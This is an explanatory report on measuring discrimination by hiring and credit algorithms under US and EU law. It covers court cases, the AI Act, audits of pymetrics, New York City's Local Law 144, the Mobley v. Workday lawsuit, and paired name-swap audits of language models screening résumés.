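British judges disagreed about these figures. The High Court had found the gap too small, and the Court of Appeal had found it large enough. The House of Lords made the final decision in *Regina v. Secretary of State for Employment, ex parte Seymour Smith* (2000), by which time the judges had figures for nine years. The gap had stayed between 7.1 and 8.8 percentage points from 1985 to 1991, the year the women were dismissed, and fell to 4.3 points by 1993. The judges decided by three to two that such a persistent gap was considerable. Lord Nicholls, in the majority, wrote that the figures were "in borderline country" and that different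 minds could reach different conclusions about them.

The women lost anyway, because the majority thought the rule was justified. The government said that employers would hire more people if they could dismiss new staff without being sued. Its evidence was thin. It relied mainly on reports that small percentages of employers thought dismissal law might discourage recruitment, and nothing showed that hiring had risen after 1985. Lord Nicholls accepted this evidence because governments need room to try policies. A private employer can't count on the same leeway, since *Bilka-Kaufhaus* requires a business to show a real need. Lord Nicholls also said that a government whose rule disadvantages women has to monitor the results, and that the rule can become unlawful if the expected benefits never appear. A company that uses a hiring model for six years could reasonably be held to the same standard.

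### Percentages of whom?

In other cases the Court of Justice has looked at who makes up the disadvantaged group. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) collects the figures. In *Moreno* (2012), the Court considered it enough that at least 80% of the part-time workers affected were women. In two other cases about part-time work, women were about 87% and 88% of those affected. An adviser to the Court suggested in 1995 that 60% would probably be too low. The 80% in *Moreno* is unrelated to the four-fifths rule, which compares selection rates.

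This way of counting can mislead because it depends on how many men and women there are to begin with. Men were 61% of the British workforce in *Seymour-Smith*, so women made up only about 47% of the people the two-year rule excluded, even though a woman was more likely than a man to be excluded. The Court recognised the problem and said judges should compare the proportions within each sex.

The distortion is greater for small minorities. The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, dealt with Czech special schools in which Roma children made up between 50% and 90% of a class. Roma were only about 2% of the population, so they were over-represented by a factor of at least 25, far more than women in any of the cases about part-time work. Wachter and colleagues nevertheless describe the 50% to 90% share as a lower threshold than the one in the sex discrimination cases.

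### The 60% and 51% example under both systems

In an earlier example, an employer selected 600 of 1,000 men and 510 of 1,000 women. These rates passed the four-fifths rule but gave a z-score of 4.05.

| | Title VII | EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Is the gap large enough? | Probably, because it is statistically significant | Uncertain, because it is only slightly wider than the one in *Seymour-Smith* |
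| Who has to justify the screen? | The employer | The employer |
| Who has to deal with alternatives? | The women must prove that one exists and that the employer refuses to adopt it | The employer must show that nothing less harmful would do |

The lack of a fixed number doesn't make EU law stricter. On these figures, the women could lose at the first step in Europe and win it in the US. They would have a better chance in Europe if the employer had used the same screen for years with the same result. If they got past the first step, the EU rules would favour them, because they would not have to find a better hiring model without access to the employer's data.

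With only 100 men and 100 women, the first step could instead be easier for the women in Europe than in the US. The same selection rates would give a z of about 1.3, so a US court would probably attribute the gap to chance. A European judge would also worry about such small numbers, but the women might not have to rely on them. If they could show that the screen marked down part-time experience, for example, they could use national figures on who works part-time.

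### When a court needs no statistics

Claimants in the EU do not have to use statistics. The directives refer to a practice that "would put" people at a disadvantage, so a court can act on a harm that is likely but has not yet happened. In *Feryn* (2008), a Belgian firm said publicly that it would not hire immigrants. The Court of Justice found this to be direct discrimination and did not require proof that the firm had turned anyone away.

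The Court has been much stricter with claimants when the link to a protected characteristic is not obvious. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender asked for extra identification from a car-loan customer born outside the EU. The customer argued that this disadvantaged people who were not ethnically Danish. The Court replied that country of birth alone does not establish ethnic origin, and asked for a specific comparison. Anyone challenging a credit model that uses country of birth, which the EU directives do not protect, would therefore need to show which ethnic group the model disadvantages, and for that they would probably need statistics after all. In the US, they could claim national-origin discrimination.

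Two rulings by national bodies apply these rules to automated scores. The first came from Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal in March 2018. A man tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the finance company refused him because of a score based on his sex, age, first language and place of residence. The company had not looked at his income or his own payment history. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers, because the lower-scoring groups had defaulted more often. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker.

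The Tribunal found direct discrimination and ordered the company to stop, under threat of a €100,000 fine. It did not need to compare approval rates, because the score used protected characteristics as inputs. The default statistics were real, but this did not help the company. Only the part of the ruling about sex rests on an EU directive. Finnish law also protects age, language and other personal characteristics in services, so a credit case can depend heavily on the country. The ruling's reasoning would not cover a model that dropped all four inputs and reconstructed them from others. A court would have to treat that as possible indirect discrimination.

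In December 2020, the Bologna labour court considered a neutral rule used by Deliveroo, a food-delivery company. Deliveroo ranked its riders by how reliable they were and how often they worked at busy times, and let those with high scores book shifts before the others. Riders lost points if they missed a booked shift or cancelled it less than 24 hours beforehand, whatever the reason. Italian trade unions sued, arguing that this penalised riders who went on strike.

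Deliveroo answered that it treated everyone alike. The court saw that as the problem, because the ranking treated a striker the same as someone who hadn't bothered to come. The company could take reasons for absence into account and already did for some accidents and for faults in its app. The court found indirect discrimination on grounds of belief, which in its view included trade-union activity, and awarded the unions €50,000. It did not need to know how many strikers had lost shifts, because it could tell from the rule that they would.

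Both rulings depended on knowing what the score was based on. That was possible with four inputs or a rule about missed shifts, but a court would learn much less from reading the inputs of a model with a thousand of them.

### Why Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell think fairness cannot be automated

Discrimination claims usually begin when someone suspects unfair treatment. The Deliveroo riders knew they lost priority if they went on strike, but an applicant rejected by a model normally sees only their own rejection. If a model never shows a job advertisement to some group, people in that group don't know they have missed anything. Wachter and colleagues think European courts have relied heavily on intuition to recognise discrimination, and that intuition will work badly for algorithms.

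Wachter and colleagues argue that software can't simply take over the judge's task because EU law leaves too many questions open. Someone has to decide which group is disadvantaged, whom to compare it with, how serious the harm is, how large the gap must be and over what period to measure it. *Seymour-Smith* shows how far judges can differ on the last two questions. They regard this flexibility as a strength of the law. A developer who writes a threshold into a program makes a decision that belongs to the courts and applies it to every case.

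They also admit that flexibility has a drawback, because a firm that can choose its own test will choose one it passes. They therefore want courts to receive the same statistics in every case but remain free to interpret them. This is a strong argument against treating a passed test as proof that a model is lawful, but a weaker one against using a threshold to decide which models need a closer look, which is all the US agencies meant the four-fifths rule to do.

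### Conditional demographic disparity

The statistic they propose is conditional demographic disparity (CDD). It builds on the advice in *Seymour-Smith* to look at both the people who meet a condition and the people who don't. For women, the basic measure, demographic disparity (DD), is

$$\text{DD} = \frac{\text{women rejected}}{\text{everyone rejected}} - \frac{\text{women accepted}}{\text{everyone accepted}}$$

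A positive result means that women make up more of the rejected group than of the accepted group. "Conditional" means that the auditor divides applicants into strata, such as the jobs they applied for, and repeats the calculation in each. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, a tool for checking models, combines the results into a weighted average:

$$\text{CDD} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i n_i\,\text{DD}_i$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of applicants in stratum $i$, and $n$ is the total number. Suppose 2,000 people apply to an invented company, half of them for warehouse jobs and half for office jobs:

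| | Warehouse | Office | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men accepted | 600 of 800 (75%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 660 of 1,000 (66%) |
| Women accepted | 130 of 200 (65%) | 200 of 800 (25%) | 330 of 1,000 (33%) |
| Women's share of those rejected | 25.9% | 81.1% | 66.3% |
| Women's share of those accepted | 17.8% | 76.9% | 33.3% |
| DD | 8.1 points | 4.2 points | 33.0 points |

Men are twice as likely as women to get a job at the company, and the overall disparity is 33 points. Most of it arises because women mainly applied for office jobs, where the company rejects most applicants of either sex. CDD is the part of the disparity that the choice of job doesn't explain. The two strata are the same size, so CDD is the simple average of 8.1 and 4.2, or about 6 points.

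The result depends on the choice of strata. Dividing people by the job they applied for seems fair, as long as the company didn't steer women towards the office. But the earlier employer that accepted everyone from the North and nobody from the South took 80% of group A and 20% of group B. An auditor who used neighbourhoods as the strata would find nothing wrong, because there is no gap within either neighbourhood. In case 2, neighbourhood itself had no effect on who stayed, so that auditor would have been excusing the traces of the managers' prejudice.

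Stratifying by neighbourhood also raises a legal objection. The employer has to justify using neighbourhood as a reason for rejecting people. If the auditor already adjusts for neighbourhood when measuring the gap, the claimant may fail at the first step, and the employer would never have to give that justification. The safest course is to report the disparity both with and without the strata and let the court hear arguments about the difference.

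CDD also shares the weakness of the part-time cases, because it measures the makeup of the accepted and rejected groups. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women selected at 60% and 51%, the basic disparity is about 9 points. With only 100 women, it falls to about 3 points, even though the selection rates are the same. CDD will therefore tend to look reassuring for small ethnic minorities unless the auditor also reports selection rates. In the average, a disparity against men in one stratum can also offset a disparity against women in another, and dividing applicants into many strata may leave too few people in each to distinguish a real gap from chance.

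Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues tried the measure on three public datasets about reoffending, income and law students. They trained models with a constraint meant to equalise outcomes between groups, and the constraint worked differently on each dataset. They concluded that whether such a model is legally fair depends on the case and the justification, broadly as Wachter and colleagues had argued.

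### What the AI Act adds

The equality directives give a firm a reason to test its model but do not require it to. The EU's 2024 AI Act does require testing for "high-risk" systems, including those that select job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, rather than on the deployer, the employer or lender that uses it.

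Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires the provider to use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative of the people the system will assess, and as free of errors as possible. The data must also suit the place where the system will operate, so a provider could not assume that a model tested on applicants in Paris would work in rural Poland. The provider must document where the data came from and what they are supposed to measure, examine them for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases.

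Complying with these duties would have exposed some of the failures in earlier sections, such as a label that measures resemblance to current staff. But Article 10 sets no limit on the gap between groups and does not specify how to measure it, so a provider still has to guess what gap a court would consider too large. The article also concerns the data used to build and test a system, and the people in those data can differ a good deal from the applicants a particular employer later rejects.

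To look for ethnic bias, a provider needs to know people's ethnicity. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, treats ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation as special categories of data, which firms may use only for specific reasons. Sex and age are not special categories, so bias by sex or age is easier to test for. US lenders face a similar problem with race and estimate it from surnames and addresses, but that method needs census figures by race, which many European countries do not collect. EU privacy law would probably also treat the estimates as sensitive.

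The original AI Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to correct bias. Van Bekkum (2025), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, analysed this rule as a response to the clash between equality law and data protection. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that rule with a new Article 4a, which extends the permission to deployers and to providers of other AI systems and models. An employer can therefore use sensitive data to check a screening tool bought from a vendor. The article expressly imposes no duty to test on these additional firms. The final text requires any such use of sensitive data to remain strictly necessary, which the EU's data protection authorities had recommended in January 2026, according to National Law Review.

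The firm may use sensitive data only if it cannot detect and correct the bias with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, and it must record why. It has to restrict access and may not let other parties see the data. That could make an outside audit difficult, and a monitor like Relman Colfax might have to send its code to the lender and receive only totals in return. The firm must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. It could keep the totals, but a claimant who later wanted to repeat the test with different strata would not have the data to do so.

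The new regulation also postponed the high-risk duties for hiring and credit systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The permission to use sensitive data applies sooner so that providers can prepare. If their work requires it, national equality bodies can obtain the documents that firms keep under the act, and this may eventually give claimants some of the evidence they now lack.

Systems already on the market before December 2027 are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A lender could keep using an old scoring model for years and argue that retraining it on newer data does not change its design. The equality directives still cover that model, but someone would first have to suspect discrimination.

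## What have audits of deployed hiring tools found?

Outsiders rarely see how a hiring model treated real applicants, because employers and vendors hold the records. One exception is pymetrics, a company that screened applicants with online games. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 4.2 million applications made between December 2018 and December 2022 to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Pymetrics supplied the data under an agreement that let it remove confidential company information but not block or change the findings.

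### Screening applicants with games

Applicants played 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as appetite for risk, trust and planning ability. The games contained no overt demographic information. To build a model for a client, pymetrics had at least 50 of the client's current employees in the job play the games, then trained the model to tell them apart from random people in its database, so the model learned to predict resemblance to current staff.

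The finished model scored each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommended anyone above 0.5, about 58% of applicants on average. Bommasani and colleagues treat the rest as rejected, since an average position drew 2,404 applications and recruiters could hardly have read them all. This assumption is reasonable, but they did not see the employers' final decisions, and some employers used finer grades than yes or no.

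Pymetrics tried to limit disparities in every model it built. Researchers it funded inspected seven models and found that each had been trained with such a limit. The totals across all positions suggest that the limits worked, since the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. Pymetrics' own staff had published similar results.

The results changed when Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, as the federal Guidelines specify. They counted a position as showing adverse impact only if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant on the z-test.

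| Group | Selection rate, all positions | Positions tested | With adverse impact | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |

The last column applies a standard correction for false positives from running hundreds of tests. After that correction, about a quarter of Black applicants' applications still went to positions with adverse impact against them. If the models had recommended Black applicants for those positions at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 applications would have been recommended. For Asian applicants, who were far more numerous, the figure was 29,320. Sex made much less difference. After the correction, there was adverse impact against women at 17 positions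 and against men at one.

### How a total hides a gap

An invented vendor with two positions shows how the total can look so much better than its parts:

| | Analyst job | Sales job | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants recommended | 300 of 500 (60%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) |
| Black applicants recommended | 40 of 100 (40%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 280 of 500 (56%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

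The analyst model fails the four-fifths rule by a wide margin, with a z-score of about 3.7. The pooled ratio still looks fine because most of the Black applicants applied for the sales job, where the two groups do equally well. Pooling can also hide large gaps that run in opposite directions. Bommasani and colleagues imagine a vendor that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, but whose total recommendations for men and women might be equal.

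Pooling can create a gap as well as hide one. In the earlier example of warehouse and office jobs, women did much worse than men overall, mainly because more of them had applied for jobs where most applicants were rejected. Testing by position avoids both errors because it compares people who competed for the same job. It also fits the reasoning in *Connecticut v. Teal*, where promoting some Black candidates did not excuse a test that had excluded others. Pymetrics' totals are an even weaker defence than Connecticut's because they combine the decisions of 156 employers, and a Black applicant rejected by one company does not benefit from another company's better record.

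The study does not establish why models trained to limit disparities still produced them. One plausible reason is that applicants differed from the people in the data used to balance the models, as Raghavan and Kim warned could happen.

The main weakness of these results is that about 60% of applicants did not state their race. Bommasani and colleagues think they undercounted the harm, because they missed many of the people affected and had to leave out positions where fewer than 30 applicants stated their race. They are probably right about the number of people. The share of positions is less certain, because applicants who state their race may do better or worse at the games than those who don't, which could raise or lower the ratios.

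The researchers also had no measure of validity and could not tell whether pymetrics had a less discriminatory alternative. If the games did predict who would do each job well, employers might have been able to justify the gaps as a business necessity. Many of the applicants lived outside the United States (London was the most common city in the data), so the four-fifths rule is a benchmark rather than local law for many of these positions.

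### Rejected everywhere

Because each applicant had a single ID, the researchers could follow the same person across employers. Someone who applies to four companies that all use the same vendor may not get four separate chances. Bommasani and colleagues use the term "systemic rejection" for cases where a person is rejected from every position they apply to.

If every application had the average 42% chance of rejection, independently of the others, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected for all four. The actual figure was 10%. For people who applied to exactly ten positions, the same calculation gives about one in 6,000 with no recommendation at all, but the actual figure was 4%, or about 20 people out of only 522. The study's own baseline uses each position's actual rejection rate, so it accounts for people who apply mainly to selective jobs. Systemic rejection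 was still more common than that baseline for every number of applications.

Some employers shared a model, so an applicant got the same score from each of them. There were 42 shared models, but they explain little of the result because few people applied to two companies that used the same one. More often, different models scored the same input. Pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, so one bad performance counted in every application the person made during that time.

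For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues looked at an experiment in which the economists Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The share of fictitious applicants who heard from no company was close to what would be expected if the companies had decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess may therefore be specific to screening by a single vendor.

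This comparison is weaker than it looks because the economists made their fictitious applicants about equally attractive, so none of them was a poor candidate everywhere. Real applicants differ, and even recruiters working independently would tend to agree about the weakest. Some of the excess at pymetrics may therefore reflect real differences in suitability, which the study could not measure. But the games must give some people the wrong result. In an ordinary job search, those people could hope that the next employer would judge them differently, but an employer that also uses pymetrics might well repeat the mistake.

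The researchers also asked whether rejected applicants had chosen the wrong jobs. Pymetrics ran 495 of its models on a random sample of 939 applicants, and even the least successful person got a recommendation from 52 of them. But a recommendation only gets an application in front of a recruiter, and nobody applies for 495 jobs. In a more realistic simulation, people applied only to jobs linked to their own by shared applicants. They needed 25 applications to bring the rate of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

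An employer that tests its own model cannot detect systemic rejection, because its records do not show how the same applicants fared with other employers. Bommasani and colleagues want public agencies to obtain data on those outcomes from vendors, and want legislators to consider giving researchers a right to access it.

### New York City's Local Law 144

The pymetrics study depended on a vendor's cooperation, but New York City's Local Law 144 has made bias audits of automated hiring tools mandatory since July 2023. It was the first law anywhere to require such audits of commercial algorithmic systems, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024). An employer that uses an automated tool to make hiring or promotion decisions must have it independently audited every year, post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

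*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains the calculation. If the tool selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate. If it gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample. The auditor then calculates impact ratios for men and women, for the EEOC's racial and ethnic categories, and for combinations such as Black women.

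The law does not cover age, disability or pregnancy, and Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier research that attributes this partly to industry lobbying. Auditors may also omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often excludes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. The calculation does not test whether the tool predicts job performance.

Using the median can also make a scoring tool look fairer than it is in practice. In the earlier example, where two groups' average scores were half a standard deviation apart, an audit at the median would report a ratio of about 0.67 if the groups were the same size. But if the employer interviewed only a tenth of the better-scoring group, the actual ratio would be 0.37.

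The law also allows an auditor to pool data from several employers and several kinds of job, so an employer can post an audit that contains little or none of its own data. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's worked example appears to merge all the data. An audit that merged all of pymetrics' positions this way would have reported a ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants without showing the 82 positions that failed.

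Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer to keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.5 if the employer publishes the figure. Wright and colleagues explain that the law relies on disclosure. Applicants are supposed to use the results to decide where to apply, which should give employers and vendors a reason to adopt fairer tools. Other laws determine whether a disparity is illegal.

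Publishing a ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant sue and gives the employer no legal protection. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 a year for one continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, so a lawyer might reasonably advise a client with bad results not to publish them.

### Who published an audit, and what the audits contain

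In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits from 391 employers. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined job seeker might, and found audits from 18 employers and applicant notices from 13.

The other employers may not have broken the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law could therefore apply to one company but not to another that uses the same software, and each company judges for itself whether it is covered. Of 26 employers that answered a survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or is exempt from it.

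The results that employers published were suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, possibly most, violate the rule. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the students began their search.

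Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116, from only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, and 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. A single audit reports many ratios, so this share conflicts less with the earlier count than it seems to. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from sex alone, which fits the pattern at pymetrics.

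Some of these audits reveal almost nothing about how the tools treat real applicants. The law allows auditors to use test data when an employer has too few records, and some auditors used scores from a random-number generator. Random scores will be about equal across groups even if the tool's own scores are not. More than half of the audits also contained a ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate, as the law requires.

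Missing data was the most common problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. Suppose a tool selects 55% of white applicants and 50 of 100 Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.91, and another 100 applicants have not stated their race. If all of them were Black, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.45, if the tool rejected them all, to 1.36, if it selected them all. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits where they could and found that 70% of the ratios might be below 0.8. They acknowledge that this is a worst case, and the share falls to 28% if the missing applicants have the same mix of groups as everyone else.

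In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces New York City's AI hiring law and found its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Both reviews covered only companies that had published something, and a much larger number had published nothing.

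Timko and Schmidt, whose firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to adopt 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full. It refused to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about, or to study why so few people complain. The low number of complaints may not need much study, since applicants who don't know that a tool screened them have no reason to complain.

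### Mobley v. Workday

Local Law 144 places its duties on employers, although most of them license their software and cannot inspect it. Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday may settle whether applicants can hold software vendors responsible. Workday does not employ the people who apply through its platform, so Mobley first had to show that federal discrimination law could apply to the company.

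In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected Mobley's argument that Workday was an employment agency but let him argue that it was the employers' agent, as Seyfarth's *Mobley v. Workday* (2024) reports. The statutes cover employers' agents as well as employers. Lin reasoned that an employer can't escape liability by delegating a traditional function such as hiring to another company, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit*. She distinguished software that applies an employer's criteria "in a rote way" from software that takes part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, which is what Mobley alleges. Bloomberg Government reported that the EEOC supported Mobley at that stage, which was well before the agency's current leadership turned against disparate impact.

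In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for a nationwide group of applicants aged 40 or over to join Mobley's age claim. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) explains that the standard at this stage is low and the only consequence is a notice inviting people to join. Lin thought the applicants had enough in common because they all raised the question of whether Workday's recommendation system has a disparate impact on people over 40.

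In June 2026, Lin allowed claims under California law even for applicants who live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that she kept a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as employment gaps. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday denies the claims and says its tools consider only job qualifications.

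Workday is trying to stop the applicants from suing as a group. In two filings on 10 November 2026, it asked Judge Lin to decertify the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for further classes based on race, sex, age and disability. This account comes from *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), published by Bot Mutiny, a small news site. Lin will hear both matters on 9 March 2027.

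Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored, sorted, ranked or screened most of the 15,000. Customers decide whether to switch on the three features in dispute, which two companies built using different data. In their declarations, the plaintiffs described being rejected or hearing nothing from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This suggests that the features had nothing to do with many of the rejections. It doesn't show that the features are harmless, because most job applications end in rejection or silence whoever screens them, and the rates could still differ between the two groups of employers.

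Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data Workday had to hand over does not include applicants' ages. If that is right, the plaintiffs may have trouble proving even the first step of a disparate-impact case. The expert also declined to give an opinion on causation.

Both sides in Mobley's case against Workday could use the pymetrics results. They show that one vendor's models can have an adverse impact at many positions, but that the impact varies widely between positions, which fits Workday's argument that a court would have to look at each job separately. The results are not evidence about Workday's own software. Mobley's complaint alleges that Workday's tools incorporate pymetrics, while Workday says the component in question only connects employers to other companies' AI.

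If Lin breaks up the age group, its members will have to sue individually, and few probably will. Mobley's own claims would continue, and the court would still have to decide whether a vendor can be an employer's agent. So far Lin has decided only that Mobley's allegations would be enough if he proved them. A final judgment against Workday would put legal pressure on the companies that can retrain the models and that hold data from many employers. If Workday wins because its customers make the decisions, applicants will have to sue those customers one by one, and many of them know little about how the software works. Neither ruling would bind other federal courts, so a nationwide rule for vendors would have to come from the appeals courts or Congress.

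## Can the tests be applied to a general-purpose model?

Pymetrics built a separate model for each position, so researchers could test each one on the people who had applied for that job. A general-purpose model is not built for a single use. The best-known kind is the large language model, which learns from vast amounts of text and follows written instructions, called prompts. A recruiter can use one to sort résumés, and an applicant can ask the same model for interview advice. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, suspect that many smaller companies and government agencies screen résumés with these models without customizing them, though business secrecy makes reliable figures hard to find.

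### What the tests take for granted

The four-fifths rule and the z-test compare selection rates between groups, so both need decisions that can be counted and a pool of people who could have been selected. The auditor must know or estimate each person's group, and the procedure has to stay the same long enough for the rates to be measured. If there is a gap, someone has to justify it by showing that the procedure serves a legitimate purpose.

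| The test needs | Model screening résumés for one employer | Chatbot or agent |
|---|---|---|
| A decision | Yes, if it accepts, rejects or ranks people | None if it only gives advice |
| A pool of applicants | The people who applied | Often undefined |
| Known groups | The employer can ask or estimate | The developer rarely knows users' groups |
| A stable procedure | Only while the model, prompt and cut-off stay the same | Every conversation is different |
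| A purpose | Filling a particular job | Many, mostly chosen by users |
| A responsible party | The employer, and perhaps its vendor | Unclear |

A résumé screener meets these conditions once an employer has settled on a model, a prompt and a cut-off. The employer can then calculate an impact ratio for that combination, but the ratio is weak evidence of the model's impact with a different prompt. A vendor may also replace the underlying model, and last year's figures would then apply only to the old version. If the model only writes a summary of each candidate, an auditor can count the recruiter's decisions instead, but it will be hard to tell how much the summaries influenced them.

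A chatbot can affect people's prospects without selecting anyone. Suppose two people ask what salary to request for the same job, and the chatbot suggests $90,000 to one and $100,000 to the other. The employer who later pays the first person less never sees either conversation. An auditor could compare the average suggestion for each group, much as lenders compare interest rates, but would need to know users' groups and account for differences in what they asked. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) calls for companies to disclose more about who uses their systems, but warns that collecting this information can endanger some people, such as non-citizens. Even a clear disparity might not violate Title VII, because the law regulates employers and employment agencies, and a chatbot advising a jobseeker is usually neither.

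Agents, models that take actions such as searching the web and sending emails, are easier to test than the table suggests. If a recruiter tells an agent to find ten engineers, it selects ten people and passes over everyone else it looked at. An auditor could use a log of every profile the agent opened as the candidate pool, although the log would omit people the search never found.

Because a general-purpose model has no fixed purpose, it is also hard to say what a fair version would do. Raman and colleagues give the example of a model altered so that it never produces racist language, which might make it useless for finding old property deeds that barred people of certain races from owning a home. They therefore decline to set a target for the model itself, such as a ratio of 0.8. They also point out that when a product built on someone else's model discriminates, the developer and the company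 using the model can each blame the other. The Workday case raises a similar dispute, but there the court knows which company supplied the software.

### What swapping a name can reveal

Researchers rarely have an employer's records, so they mostly study language models with paired audits, in which they submit applications that are identical except for a signal of group membership, such as a name. Economists developed the method to study human recruiters. In an experiment published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, and those with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. The method suits language models even better, because a researcher can submit the same résumé twice under different names, which a recruiter might notice.

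A paired audit and an impact ratio can give opposite answers. Here are two invented screens, each with 100 applicants from each group:

| | Screen 1 | Screen 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants, group A | 50 | 50 |
| Qualified applicants, group B | 30 | 60 |
| How it decides | Accepts everyone qualified | Same, but rejects 10 qualified people from group B because of their names |
| Impact ratio | 0.60 | 1.00 |
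| Decisions that change if group B's applicants get group A's names | 0 | 10 |

Screen 1 fails the four-fifths rule but would pass any name-swapping audit. Duke Power's diploma requirement would also pass, because it treated everyone without a diploma alike. A paired audit can't replace the impact ratio, because it holds constant the differences between applicants' records that disparate-impact law was developed to examine. But the impact ratio alone would miss the discrimination in Screen 2.

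The two results also have different legal consequences. An employer can defend Screen 1 by showing that the job requires the qualification. It can't defend Screen 2 that way, because rejecting people for racially distinctive names looks like disparate treatment, and business necessity is not a defence to that. A court might still ask whether an employer can intend a penalty that it didn't know its software imposed.

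### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports a paired audit of 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. The audit was modelled on the experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, which found that large US companies contacted applicants with White names 1.6 percentage points more often than those with Black names. Gao, Jiang and Yan took about 6,000 real adverts for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of candidates for each, making 24,024 pairs. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. Each model was prompted to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview for one candidate at a time.

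The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured White names by 2.12 points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and four had no statistically significant gap. Two of the nine results would lose significance after a correction for the number of models tested.

The impact ratios below assume that each model's reported callback rate is the average for the two groups. A positive gap favours White names.

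| Model | Released | Candidates advanced | Gap in points | Approximate impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | 0.93 |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | −0.16 (not significant) | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | 0.98 |

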